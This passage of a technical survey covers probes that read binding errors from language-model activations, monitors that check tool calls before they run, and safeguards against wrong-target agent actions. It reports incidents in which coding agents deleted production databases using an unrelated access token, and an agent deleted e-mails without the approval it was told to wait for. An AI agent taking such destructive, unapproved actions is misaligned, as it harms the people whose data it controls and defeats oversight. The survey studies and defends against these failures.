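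In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli and colleagues looked for wrong answers where a probe could still read the right pairing from the model's vectors. They call these errors legible.

### Reading the right value behind a wrong answer

Their task is much like the one in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*. Each text pairs eight nouns with obligations from a pool of 25 action words, adds 64 random tokens of filler and asks for the obligation of one noun. Every text makes new pairs. The study covers 16 open-weight models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each run used 600 texts and the vectors at the last token of the question:

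1. Fit a probe at every layer on the first 200 texts, to predict the right obligation.
2. Choose the layer whose probe does best on the next 200.
3. Refit that probe on all 400 texts and test it on the last 200.

Step 2 needs its own texts because a model has dozens of layers. Choosing the best layer on the test texts would favor layers that scored well by chance and inflate the result.

The main result counts only the test texts that the model got wrong. Picking a listed obligation at random would be right 12.5% of the time, and the probes beat that by 19.6 percentage points on average (95% interval: 10.1 to 29.6). The probes' median accuracy was 29%, ranging from 8% for Pythia-410M to 65% for OPT-1.3B. These figures cover 14 models because the other two, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, made too few errors.

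In the typical model, then, the probe missed the right obligation on most errors. If the probe is always right on a share p of the errors and at chance among the eight obligations on the rest, then p + (1 − p)/8 = 0.29, which gives p ≈ 0.19. By this rough estimate, the right obligation was decodable in about one error in five.

The share of errors on which the probe was right varies a lot with the setup, even for a single model. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 64%. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports a follow-up with six pairs, in which the probe was right on 225 of 272 errors (83%) for the same model, and on 95% in a separate implementation. Early in the model's training, the probe was right on only 75 of 330 errors (23%).

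When a probe fails to find the right value in the vector at the end of the question, the vectors at the list's tokens may still contain the pairing. The percentages therefore measure how often a probe can read the right value at the point where the model answers, not how often the model failed to bind it.

### Same list, different question

A probe could do well on errors without decoding any pairing. For example, if a model always failed on the fourth of the eight nouns and answered correctly about the other seven, a probe that always output the fourth obligation would be right about every error, regardless of the question.

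To rule out probes that ignore the question, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and asked about all eight nouns in turn. Such a probe would give the same obligation all eight times and be right once, whether it reads the most recent obligation, the one in a particular position or just one that the text mentions. The actual probes were right between 11% and 98% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the one-in-eight baseline by 37.1 percentage points on average. Only the probe for Pythia-410M failed to beat it.

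This control covers all questions, including those the model answered correctly. It is good evidence that the probes generally read which obligation belongs to the noun in question, but weaker evidence that they do so when the model answers wrongly.

A separate implementation with four pairs and no filler gave similar results. Across eight models, the probe was right on 47% to 80% of the questions the model answered wrongly, compared with 25% for guessing. In the four models tested this way, changing the noun in the question moved the probe's reading to the new noun's obligation in 73% to 87% of cases.

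Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, also found that the right answer can often be decoded from a model's activations when it answers wrongly. They gave Qwen2.5-3B texts that assign values to two variables, with 256 tokens of filler. When the model named a wrong candidate, a probe on its last layer found the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing among about 50 candidates. The 2% baseline is too low, because the text assigns only two values and the task's template asks about the first variable, so a probe could succeed by always reading the first value. A control that changed the question would have shown whether it did.

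### Disagreement as a warning

If a probe can sometimes read the right value when the model answers wrongly, disagreement between the probe and the model might reveal the error. Ravulapalli and colleagues score each answer by the probe's confidence and make the score negative if the probe and the model disagree. For example, if the probe is 90% confident of a different obligation from the one the model gave, the score is −0.9.

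They measured how well this score separates right answers from wrong ones by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how much the score improved AUROC over three measures that need no probe.

| Measure without a probe | Gain in AUROC from the disagreement score | 95% interval |
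|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence (gap between its two highest scores) | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Entropy of the answer probabilities | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is zero when the model puts all its probability on one obligation and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across them. Since the last interval includes zero, the study can't establish that the probe adds anything to entropy, which anyone with the output probabilities can compute.

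The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's, with a gain of 0.003. This makes sense because a probe can be confident of the right obligation while the model names a wrong one.

Individual models also varied widely around the average. The disagreement score beat entropy by 0.183 in Pythia-1.4B, where the probe read pairings well, but fell 0.117 below it in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where the probe read them poorly. It beat entropy by 0.084 in Qwen2.5-14B, the most accurate model, but that figure is imprecise because the model made only about four errors in each set of 200 texts.

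### Steering the answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues then used the probe's reading to change the answer, in texts with six pairs and 256 tokens of filler. They first averaged the vectors for each obligation, which gives a typical vector μ for each. If the model names obligation e and the probe reads a different one, ĉ, they add

α‖h‖ · (μ_ĉ − μ_e) / ‖μ_ĉ − μ_e‖

to the vector h at the end of the question. This moves h away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, by half of h's own length when α = 0.5. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the probe and the model agree, nothing changes. The procedure never uses the right answer.

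Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average (95% interval: 6.6 to 28.0). For comparison, the last column of the table shows results when the researchers steered towards the right answer instead of the probe's reading.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Right answers damaged | Errors repaired with the right target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
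| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 7% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 21% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 11% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 21% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 36% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 6% | 100% |

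The two most accurate models gained almost nothing because they had few errors to repair and many right answers to damage. Out of 1,000 questions, Qwen2.5-14B would get about 110 wrong and 890 right. Repairing 52% of the errors would fix about 57 answers, while damaging 6% of the right answers would spoil about 53.

The last column helps explain the weak results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering repaired 94% of errors when given the right target, so the probe's misreadings were the main obstacle. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even the right target repaired only 18%, so the edited vector had little control over the answer. Random vectors of the same length repaired 2% to 18% of errors, which shows that the direction matters, not just the disturbance.

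The method also generalizes poorly. In the separate implementation, which used a fixed layer and strength, steering towards the probe's reading repaired at most 19% of errors in four small models outside the Pythia family. Even steering towards the correct target repaired only 13% to 38%.

Adding the probe's reading to the prompt as text worked about as well as editing vectors. It raised accuracy by 20.5 percentage points on average across six models, but lowered it by 5.3 points in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. When Karim and colleagues had a program repeat the true pairing every 128 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. This shows that distance caused the failures, but it doesn't offer a way to detect them, because the program already had the right answer.

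### Pairings that change or hold only in part

The positive results apply to pairings that the text states once and never changes. Ravulapalli and colleagues also tested overwritten pairings, where a later instruction replaces the obligation, and scoped pairings, which hold only inside a stated part of the text. When Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly, the probe was right 30.7% of the time for overwritten pairings and 28.4% for scoped ones, close to the rate for picking a listed value at random. Stating the overwriting rule in the prompt didn't help the model, which answered 22.1% of questions correctly with the rule and 24.9% without it.

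A correction to Moreno's account number is an overwritten pairing, so this kind of probe may be least useful after an update and could point to the old number. In the boxes task, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probes identified a box's original contents 54% to 87% of the time and its current contents at most 29% of the time. That fits the earlier finding that models leave the original pairings in place and work out the current state when asked.

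Variables in short Python programs were an exception. In six models, probes could often read a variable's current value when the model gave a wrong one. But the probes never did better than the model's own output scores, in which the right value often ranked second.

### Why other attempts at repair failed

Two other studies from 2026 detected errors from internal vectors but corrected few or none of them.

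In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the 144. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the best of several attempts to steer the model corrected only 19 of its 79 misses and undid 4 correct detections. Another edit, which strengthened internal features associated with hazards, changed no answers.

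In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions. They computed the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones and pushed the models' vectors both ways along it, at several strengths. This corrected no wrong answers in any model. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, output confidence detected errors better than the probe did.

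| Study | What steering aims at | Errors corrected | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | A particular obligation, chosen for each question | 10% to 67% | 3% to 36% |
| Basu and colleagues (best result) | One direction for all cases | 24% | 6% |
| Roy and colleagues | One direction for all questions | 0% | Not reported |

The difference in aim probably explains much of the disagreement. A direction that is the same for every trivia question can't specify a particular answer, and some of the models may never have learned the answer. In the binding task, the text always states the right obligation, and the edit points to one of six candidates. But the tasks, models and layers also differ, and Ravulapalli and colleagues didn't try their method on the other two tasks. The studies are therefore compatible, and none of them shows that readable errors can be repaired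 in general.

The gap Basu and colleagues report between what the model represents and what it does is also less certain than it looks. They get a 53-point gap by subtracting the 45% of hazards detected from an AUROC of 98.2%, but AUROC measures ranking, not the share of hazards detected. The detection rate also rose to 73% when a better program interpreted the model's replies.

The probe may also have had an easier task than the researchers intended. One physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while the other half were real patient messages and mostly harmless. A classifier that only recognised which half a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

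### Recalled knowledge and newly made pairs

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) object in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes for errors mostly detect whether a model is recalling something it learned, whether or not the result is true. Their example is a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago. That link produces a right answer about where he studied and a wrong one about where he was born, so the vectors look alike for both answers.

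To test this, researchers sorted wrong answers by how much each depended on attention to the person or thing in the question. In Llama-3-8B, a probe separated weakly dependent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93. For strongly dependent errors, which came from a learned but misleading association, the AUROC was only 0.69.

This objection doesn't explain the results in *Legible Failures*. Each text pairs nouns and obligations at random, so nothing a model learned in training can indicate which obligation belongs to which noun. A probe that beats the baseline must be using information from the text. Random pairing doesn't rule out that the probe uses only the order of the list, so the control with changed questions is also necessary.

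Even with new pairs, a model could select the wrong row and then fetch that row's value in the normal way, and its vectors may then look just like those of a correct lookup. The probe would then read the same wrong value that the model gives. Some of the errors that the probes missed could be of this sort, but the study didn't test for it. Real customer records also contain familiar names and companies, so recalled knowledge could interfere with lookups there, which it can't do in the experiment.

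### Information that a probe can read and information that the model uses

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends testing this by removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small transformers trained to close nested brackets, as in ([{}]). A probe could estimate how many brackets were open at each point. Removing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy on the harder versions of the task, but blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points. Further edits suggested that attention does use the probe's directions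 to some extent.

A vector can also affect a model's output when probes can read little from it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision models that count objects, replacing some such vectors changed the count. A poor probe result therefore doesn't prove that a vector is irrelevant.

Karim and colleagues express the gap as a ratio:

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Here V is the right value, H is the vector at the end of the question and Y is the model's choice among the candidates. If eight values are equally likely, V contains 3 bits. If H carries all 3 bits about V and Y carries 1, η is one third.

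A low ratio doesn't show where the information was lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two possible answers, A and B. The model always scores A at 0, and it scores B at −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. It therefore always answers A, which means its choice carries no information and η is zero. But B's score still shows which answer is right, so the information reached the output scores without changing which one was highest.

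They checked whether information disappears between the final vector and the output scores in Pythia-1.4B by fitting a separate classifier to each. On 193 errors, the vector classifier was right 14.0% of the time and the score classifier 18.1%, with no detectable difference in their predictions overall. This gives no sign that information is lost, but guessing at random among the six listed obligations would be right 16.7% of the time, so neither classifier recovered much information. The test used different wording from the training texts and few examples per obligation, which may explain the poor results.

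Steering along a direction found with a probe can change the model's answer, but the unedited model may not use that direction. Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps are better evidence of what the model uses, though they explain how it finds an answer, not why the answer is sometimes wrong.

Karim and colleagues provide the closest causal evidence on errors. They copied parts of successful runs into failed ones. Across three model families, late attention layers tended to restore the right value, while late MLPs, which process each token separately, tended to work against it.

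## Could internal states be used to check a tool call before it runs?

A tool call is complete before it takes effect, so software can compare it with the model's internal vectors and block it if they don't match. Blocking a call is easier than correcting an error, because software can stop a refund to the wrong account without knowing the right one. But the check has to run on every call, and if nearly all calls are correct, false alarms can become its main drawback.

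### Turning vectors into statements

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a monitor that uses binding IDs. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru," it should output LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru) without asking the model a question. Software could then compare this output with the model's answers.

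They used Tulu-2-13B and texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Separate probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has one direction per possible value. That direction is the average vector for the value minus the average over all values. At each token, the probe outputs the value whose direction best matches the token's vector, or nothing if no match is strong enough.

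The monitor must then decide which values belong to which name. The tag differences described earlier allow researchers to swap two tags, but they don't show how an entity's tag matches its attribute's tag. Feng and colleagues therefore erased the tags and looked for directions that restore the pairing:

1. Take a text with two pairs. Move both entity tags to their midpoint and both attribute tags to theirs, so that the model can only guess between the two attributes.
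2. Add a vector x to the first entity and subtract it from the second. Do the same to the attributes with a vector y.
3. Measure F(x, y), the average probability of the right answer to questions about the two entities. It should rise above 0.5 only if x and y match in the way a pair's tags do.
4. Compute the matrix of second derivatives H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF, which captures how x and y act together. Singular value decomposition then ranks its directions by strength, and the top 50, out of 5,120 dimensions, form the binding subspace.

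The similarity of two tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ zₜ,

where zₛ and zₜ are their vectors, U holds the 50 directions and S their strengths. The monitor assigns each country, occupation and food to the name with the highest similarity.

Interchange interventions support this choice of subspace. In texts about three people, swapping only these 50 dimensions between two names also swapped their attributes, even though the search had used texts about two people. Swapping random subspaces could not do this without also changing the content.

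The probes were trained on simple template sentences. For the harder tests, GPT-3.5 rewrote such texts as short stories and translated them into Spanish. The table shows how often all six statements about a text were right. In the last two columns, the text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite."

| Text | Probes | Asking the model | Probes, with the instruction | Asking the model, with the instruction |
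|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 100% | 98% | 7% |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 55% | 4% |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% | 24% | 6% |

The instruction made the model's answers much less accurate but hardly affected the probes, so the model's vectors can hold the right pairing even when it answers incorrectly. However, the researchers provoked these failures on purpose. Without the instruction, the probes made at least one mistake in 45% of the stories, while the model did so in 7%, so in at least 38% of the stories the probes would have contradicted a model that had every fact right.

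Checking a tool call against a list of statements decoded from the model's internal states could catch some retrieval errors in the shop example. If the list pairs Moreno with 40718 and the model calls the refund tool for Moreno with 40781, the mismatch would reveal the error. But if the model had bound the wrong number to Moreno, the list would contain the same mistake as the call. The check would also miss a reference error, where the model picks the wrong Alex, because the list would correctly pair Whitfield with 40781 without showing which Alex the employee meant.

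The method also needs a direction for every possible value, learned in advance, so it would have none for an account number that wasn't in the probes' training data. The experiment had only 14 to 60 values of each kind. The monitor infers the relation from the kind of value, so it couldn't tell Moreno's current account number from his previous one. The grid of entities and relations that Dai and colleagues found might help with that, but they did not build a monitor from it. The shop has eight customers, and the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third even when there were only three.

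### The choice of tool is a separate question

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict which tool a request needs before the model writes the call. They average the last-token vectors of two or three requests for the same tool to get a "tool vector", then find the tool vector closest to each new request. Adding the difference between two tool vectors can also switch the model's choice.

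The study covers 12 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In the eight main models, which all have at least 4 billion, the edit produced the intended tool name for 56% to 78% of tool pairs. The paper's ICML abstract reports 93% to 100% for models of that size. The full paper counts only complete tool names, and scores based on the first token alone are much higher.

The same vectors seemed to predict errors. According to the abstract, requests almost equally close to two tool vectors led to 14 to 21 times as many wrong calls in two Gemma models as requests clearly closest to one. In the full paper, the gap between the two closest tools separates wrong calls from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 in three models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common test of tool use.

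Most of that result came from how the researchers built the tool vectors. For tools with no example requests, they built the vectors from written descriptions. Nearly all the errors involved lists in which at least two tools had examples. Checking only whether a list was of this kind, without looking at the model, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the gap had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.63.

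A test with ten similar tools per request produced more errors, between 252 and 284 per model. Holding back the 30% of calls with the smallest gaps would have stopped 56%, 34% and 59% of the errors in the three models. Choosing which calls to hold back by the difference between the output probabilities of the two best candidates' first tokens would have stopped 53%, 55% and 64%, and it requires no probe.

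These results concern only which tool the model calls. `issue_refund` has the same tool vector whether the money goes to Moreno or Whitfield, so this method can't detect an action on the wrong target. Wu and colleagues also tried to change an argument from "Tokyo" to "Paris" while keeping the tool the same, but failed in all 30 attempts. They made the edit only at the last token of the prompt, so an edit made while the model was writing the argument might work.

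### Probes for argument values

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, probed the last token of completed calls to tell correct calls from incorrect ones. They tested 18 models on 750 requests each and left the least accurate models out of the probe analysis. The probes had an AUROC above 0.80 on most of the remaining models, and they worked better on 70-billion-parameter models than on models with about 8 billion.

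The probes were compared with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to its own call. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones, so the probes had less of an advantage in the larger models.

Those figures cover every kind of error, including missing arguments and wrong types. On a second dataset of about 35,800 requests, probes trained only on wrong values also reached an AUROC above 0.9. But when probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the best results were only about 0.70 to 0.75. The probes had apparently learned features of their training dataset as well as signs of error. The results also don't distinguish between values taken from another record and values the model made up.

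Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, look specifically for values that the user never supplied. Their Latent Critic is an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. It processes the call as the model writes it and then outputs a verdict such as "ungrounded: date". The table shows AUROC for invented values.

| Detector | Qwen3-4B, similar tasks | Qwen3-4B, unfamiliar tasks | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, similar tasks | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, unfamiliar tasks |
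|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 0.833 | 0.514 |
| Second model that reads the text | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.649 |

In Qwen3-4B, the critic's estimated probability of an invented value was only 16% after the model had written the tool's name, but rose to 95% once the model had written the name of the argument whose value it was about to invent. On trivia questions, by contrast, Roy and colleagues found that probes could detect the signal before the first word of the answer. A check for invented values may therefore have to wait until the model is writing the call, which is still early enough to stop the call from running.

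When the system blocks a call, naming the argument responsible also helps the model correct itself. On similar tasks, agents recovered in 37.0% of cases when the system named the argument and 23.9% when it did not.

The critic was trained to find missing information in a request. Its training labels indicate whether the user has supplied the information for an argument, not whether the model then used the right value. It was therefore not built to catch mix-ups between records, such as the model entering Whitfield's number when the employee clearly asked for a refund to Moreno.

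### Concepts without their pairings

A monitor could instead translate the model's vectors into words. Some researchers have proposed doing this with the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the residual stream that software can read as vocabulary. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that such a monitor would not show who does what. It would find the same concepts whether the model was planning to deceive the user or the user was planning to deceive the model. In the shop, a monitor could list "refund", both Alexes and both account numbers whether the call was right or wrong.

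Dawlah and colleagues tested whether a probe could identify which person was acting and which was acted on in sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. They used 2,400 sentences per model and varied the word order and grammar. Guessing would be right half the time.

| What the probe read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
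| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The information is in the residual stream, but a monitor that reads only the workspace would miss nearly all of it. Even the full residual stream is less useful than these results suggest, because they come from the end of the sentence and from pairs of nouns that the probe had already seen. On a new pair, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28%, below chance, which the researchers attribute to the design of the test. Accuracy on a new pair was between 59% and 64% at the person's own token. A monitor trained on some customers might therefore fail on others.

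The workspace can still affect binding even when a probe recovers little from it. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the workspace's ten most active directions at the person's token reduced accuracy on the roles from 99% to 74%, while the model could still recall which person fitted a description. The other two models showed no such specific damage. The study also tested which person acts in a sentence, not which account belongs to a customer, so it gives a reason for caution but doesn't estimate how often a monitor would miss a wrong account number.

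### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose 1% of an agent's calls are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong calls but also 10% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 calls, it flags 80 of the 100 wrong calls and 990 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about 7% of the 1,070 flagged calls are wrong.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of calls that are wrong, d the share of wrong calls that the detector catches and f the share of correct calls that it flags. If 10% of calls were wrong, 47% of this detector's alarms would be real. A test with many errors can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it would be in a reliable agent.

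The table applies published detection and false-alarm rates to the same 10,000 calls, again assuming that 100 are wrong.

| Detector | Wrong calls caught | Correct calls stopped | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeats and colleagues: probe, 70-billion-parameter models | 90 | about 3,370 | 2.6% |
| Yeats and colleagues: probe, models of about 8 billion | 90 | 4,950–5,940 | 1.5–1.8% |
| Vijayvargiya and Lokesh: Latent Critic | 39 | 99 | 28% |
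| Vijayvargiya and Lokesh: second model | 28 | 99 | 22% |
| Vijayvargiya and Lokesh: linear probe | 4 | 99 | 4% |

Yeats and colleagues set their probes to catch 90% of errors, while Vijayvargiya and Lokesh set their detectors to flag only 1% of correct calls, so the differences between rows reflect these choices as well as the detectors themselves. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's test set had only about 197 calls without an invented value, so a 1% false-alarm rate is about two calls. None of the rates is for wrong records alone.

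Whether 7% is good enough depends on how much a review costs compared with an error. If someone reviews all 1,070 alarms in the first example and recognises every wrong call, they prevent 80 errors, or one for about every 13 reviews. This is worthwhile if a wrong refund costs more than 13 reviews. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.8% of correct calls while catching 80% of the wrong ones.

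### What separates the experiments from ordinary use

Probes need access to the model's vectors. The studies above all used open-weight models, which a company can run on its own computers. A company that uses a closed model through an online service usually receives only the model's text and perhaps some output probabilities, so the provider would have to run the probe. Yeats and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to closed models.

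Long identifiers are another obstacle, since a real one can take many tokens. The probes for tool choice did not have to decode account numbers, and Feng and colleagues' probes used short lists of familiar values. The Latent Critic handled arguments ranging from one token to several sentences, but it judged whether the user had supplied the information, not whether every digit was right.

If an employee writes "Refund Alex" and nothing in the context shows which Alex they mean, a probe can at best detect the ambiguity. If a search tool has left the second Alex out of its results, the probe can't detect the ambiguity either. The limit that Zhao and colleagues proved for gates also applies to probes, because identical texts produce identical vectors.

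Finally, a probe might raise a false alarm after a correction. Tang and colleagues found no consistent record of the current state at the last token, so the probe might read Moreno's old account number and flag the agent's correct use of the new one.

### Checks that need no internal access

Output probabilities are the alternative that takes the least extra work, where the provider supplies them. The experiments on synthetic pairs did not establish that the probe outperforms the entropy of those probabilities. But entropy works poorly when a model assigns high probability to a value it has made up. In Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's test on Qwen3-4B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.674 on similar tasks but only 0.485, no better than chance, on unfamiliar ones.

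Resampling runs the same request several times and checks whether the calls agree. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) compared resampling with a classifier that reads the model's last layer while the model writes the call. Their tasks were mostly calculations, such as loan payments and body mass index.

| Model | Classifier accuracy | Resampling accuracy | Errors caught by resampling |
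|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 95% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 94% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 94% | 45% |

Resampling was more accurate in all three models and almost never flagged a correct call. Its results imply that about 24% of the calls were wrong in the first two models and 11% in Qwen-7B. If the classifier was tested on the same mix of calls, never flagging any call would have been more accurate than using it in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B. The classifier's advantage is that it needs only one run.

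Resampling may work less well for detecting wrong records. When two account numbers have similar scores, repeated samples should sometimes disagree. But if the model takes "Alex" to mean Whitfield every time, the samples will all agree on the wrong account. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that the model tended to repeat the same invented values on similar tasks. As a result, semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, had an AUROC of only 0.639.

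A second model can check any agent whose text it can read, and in Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's test it did far better than a linear probe. On unfamiliar tasks with Llama-xLAM-2-8B, it was almost as good as the Latent Critic, though neither did well. The second model's input also matters. Babu and Indukuri's re-check caught wrong records because it saw the original request without the misleading history.

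Software can also check the call against data outside the model. *StateMirror* (2026) does this for coding agents by testing conditions in the workspace, such as whether a file exists, before a call runs. In the shop, checking that the account exists would catch only account numbers that belong to nobody. If the employee has typed "Refund Alex Moreno," checking that the name on the account matches the request would also stop a refund to Whitfield.

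## Which safeguards limit the harm of a wrong-target action?

The harm of a wrong-target action depends largely on whether someone can reverse it and how soon they notice. If the shop's agent pays Moreno's refund into account 40781, the payment succeeds. The tool returns a normal receipt, the agent tells the employee that it has refunded Alex, and nobody has a reason to check until Moreno asks for his money. An invented account number usually does less damage, because the payment fails.

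OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives a rough early measure of that harm for Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser. Without safeguards, the agent made 13 errors in 100 everyday tasks. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five, including an e-mail to the wrong recipient, were possibly severe or hard to undo. It is unclear from the card whether the agent mixed up two addresses or misunderstood whom the user meant.

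### Three incidents and their causes

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Its single command deleted the production data in nine seconds.

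Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. That suggests a wrong assumption about what the volume's identifier covered. A binding error would be, for example, taking the wrong identifier from a context that listed both a staging and a production volume, and Crane's account contains no sign of one. The agent's explanation is weak evidence, though, because a model can write a plausible reason for an action without access to what caused it. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so deleting the right volume would also have been a mistake. The deletion was possible because the token, which Crane had created to manage web domains, could delete anything in the account.

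The engineer Alexey Grigorev describes another loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. He had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform began to create duplicates of existing infrastructure. Grigorev stopped it and told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from his old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the production system. The agent then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes whatever the state file lists, and so erased two and a half years of students' work.

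The command acted on the wrong target because the target came from a stale file. The command itself contained no identifier that the model could have got wrong. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run commands whose plans he hadn't reviewed, and Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop.

In the third case, from July 2025, Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding platform Replit, acknowledged that its agent had deleted production data while working in development. Fortune (2025) lists the company's fixes, including automatic separation of development and production databases. That fix suggests the agent had access it didn't need, but Masad's statement doesn't establish whether it also confused the two databases.

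Other losses look similar but happen on the right target. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion and wait for her approval. It started deleting them anyway. The agent was in the right inbox, but it had apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed her mail to fit its context, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

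None of these cases has been shown to be a binding error. Such errors may still be common in practice, since a refund to the wrong Alex gets less public attention than a deleted database. Even a company that found the wrong refund would need the agent's full context to work out the cause.

### Listing the allowed values

The simplest safeguard is a list of permitted values in the tool's schema. In Chethan's factory test, described earlier, tools with such lists reduced fabricated identifiers from 43% of requests to none. Software can also check the value after the model has written the call. In Chethan's design, a program rejects the invented station BOND-1 before the query reaches the database. The program then returns the valid identifiers, and the agent tries again with S4. Without this check, the agent would get an empty result, which it may misread as good news.

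None of Chethan's 72 requests were deliberately ambiguous, and each factory had only 6 to 14 stations, so the test provides little evidence about mix-ups among many similar records. Like the shop's schema check, a list of valid values stops fabricated values but still accepts the wrong customer's number.

A strict list could turn a harmless error into a harmful one. Suppose the employee asks for a refund for a customer who isn't on the list. A model that has to choose from eight real accounts may pay the wrong person, whereas a model that can write any number might invent one, and the payment would fail. The schema should therefore include an option such as "none of these", although Chethan didn't test one.

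A business with 20,000 customers can't put all of them in a schema. Its software could instead accept only the accounts that the latest search returned, which would also block an account number left over from an earlier conversation.

### Two designs for the refund tool

In the first design, the model types the account number and amount itself, as in the example used so far: `issue_refund(account_number="40718", amount=35)`. In the second, the software numbers the rows of the customer list and the model chooses only the row number: `issue_refund(row=1)`. Code then looks up the account number and the refund due in that row and makes the payment.

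| What the model does wrong | It types both values | It picks a row |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps the last two digits of Moreno's number | Whitfield gets $35 | Cannot happen |
| Combines Moreno's account with Nair's amount | Moreno gets $120 | Cannot happen |
| Invents a value | The payment fails, unless 46620 is a real account | Code rejects row 9 |
| Understands "Alex Moreno" but uses Nair's row | Nair gets $120 | Nair gets $120 |
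| Takes "Alex" to mean Whitfield | Whitfield gets $90 | Whitfield gets $90 |

The second design removes copying errors because the model never writes the account number. It also keeps the account and the amount together, since code takes both from one row. But the row number is itself an attribute, so the model still has to bind row 1 to Moreno. It also still has to work out which Alex the employee means.

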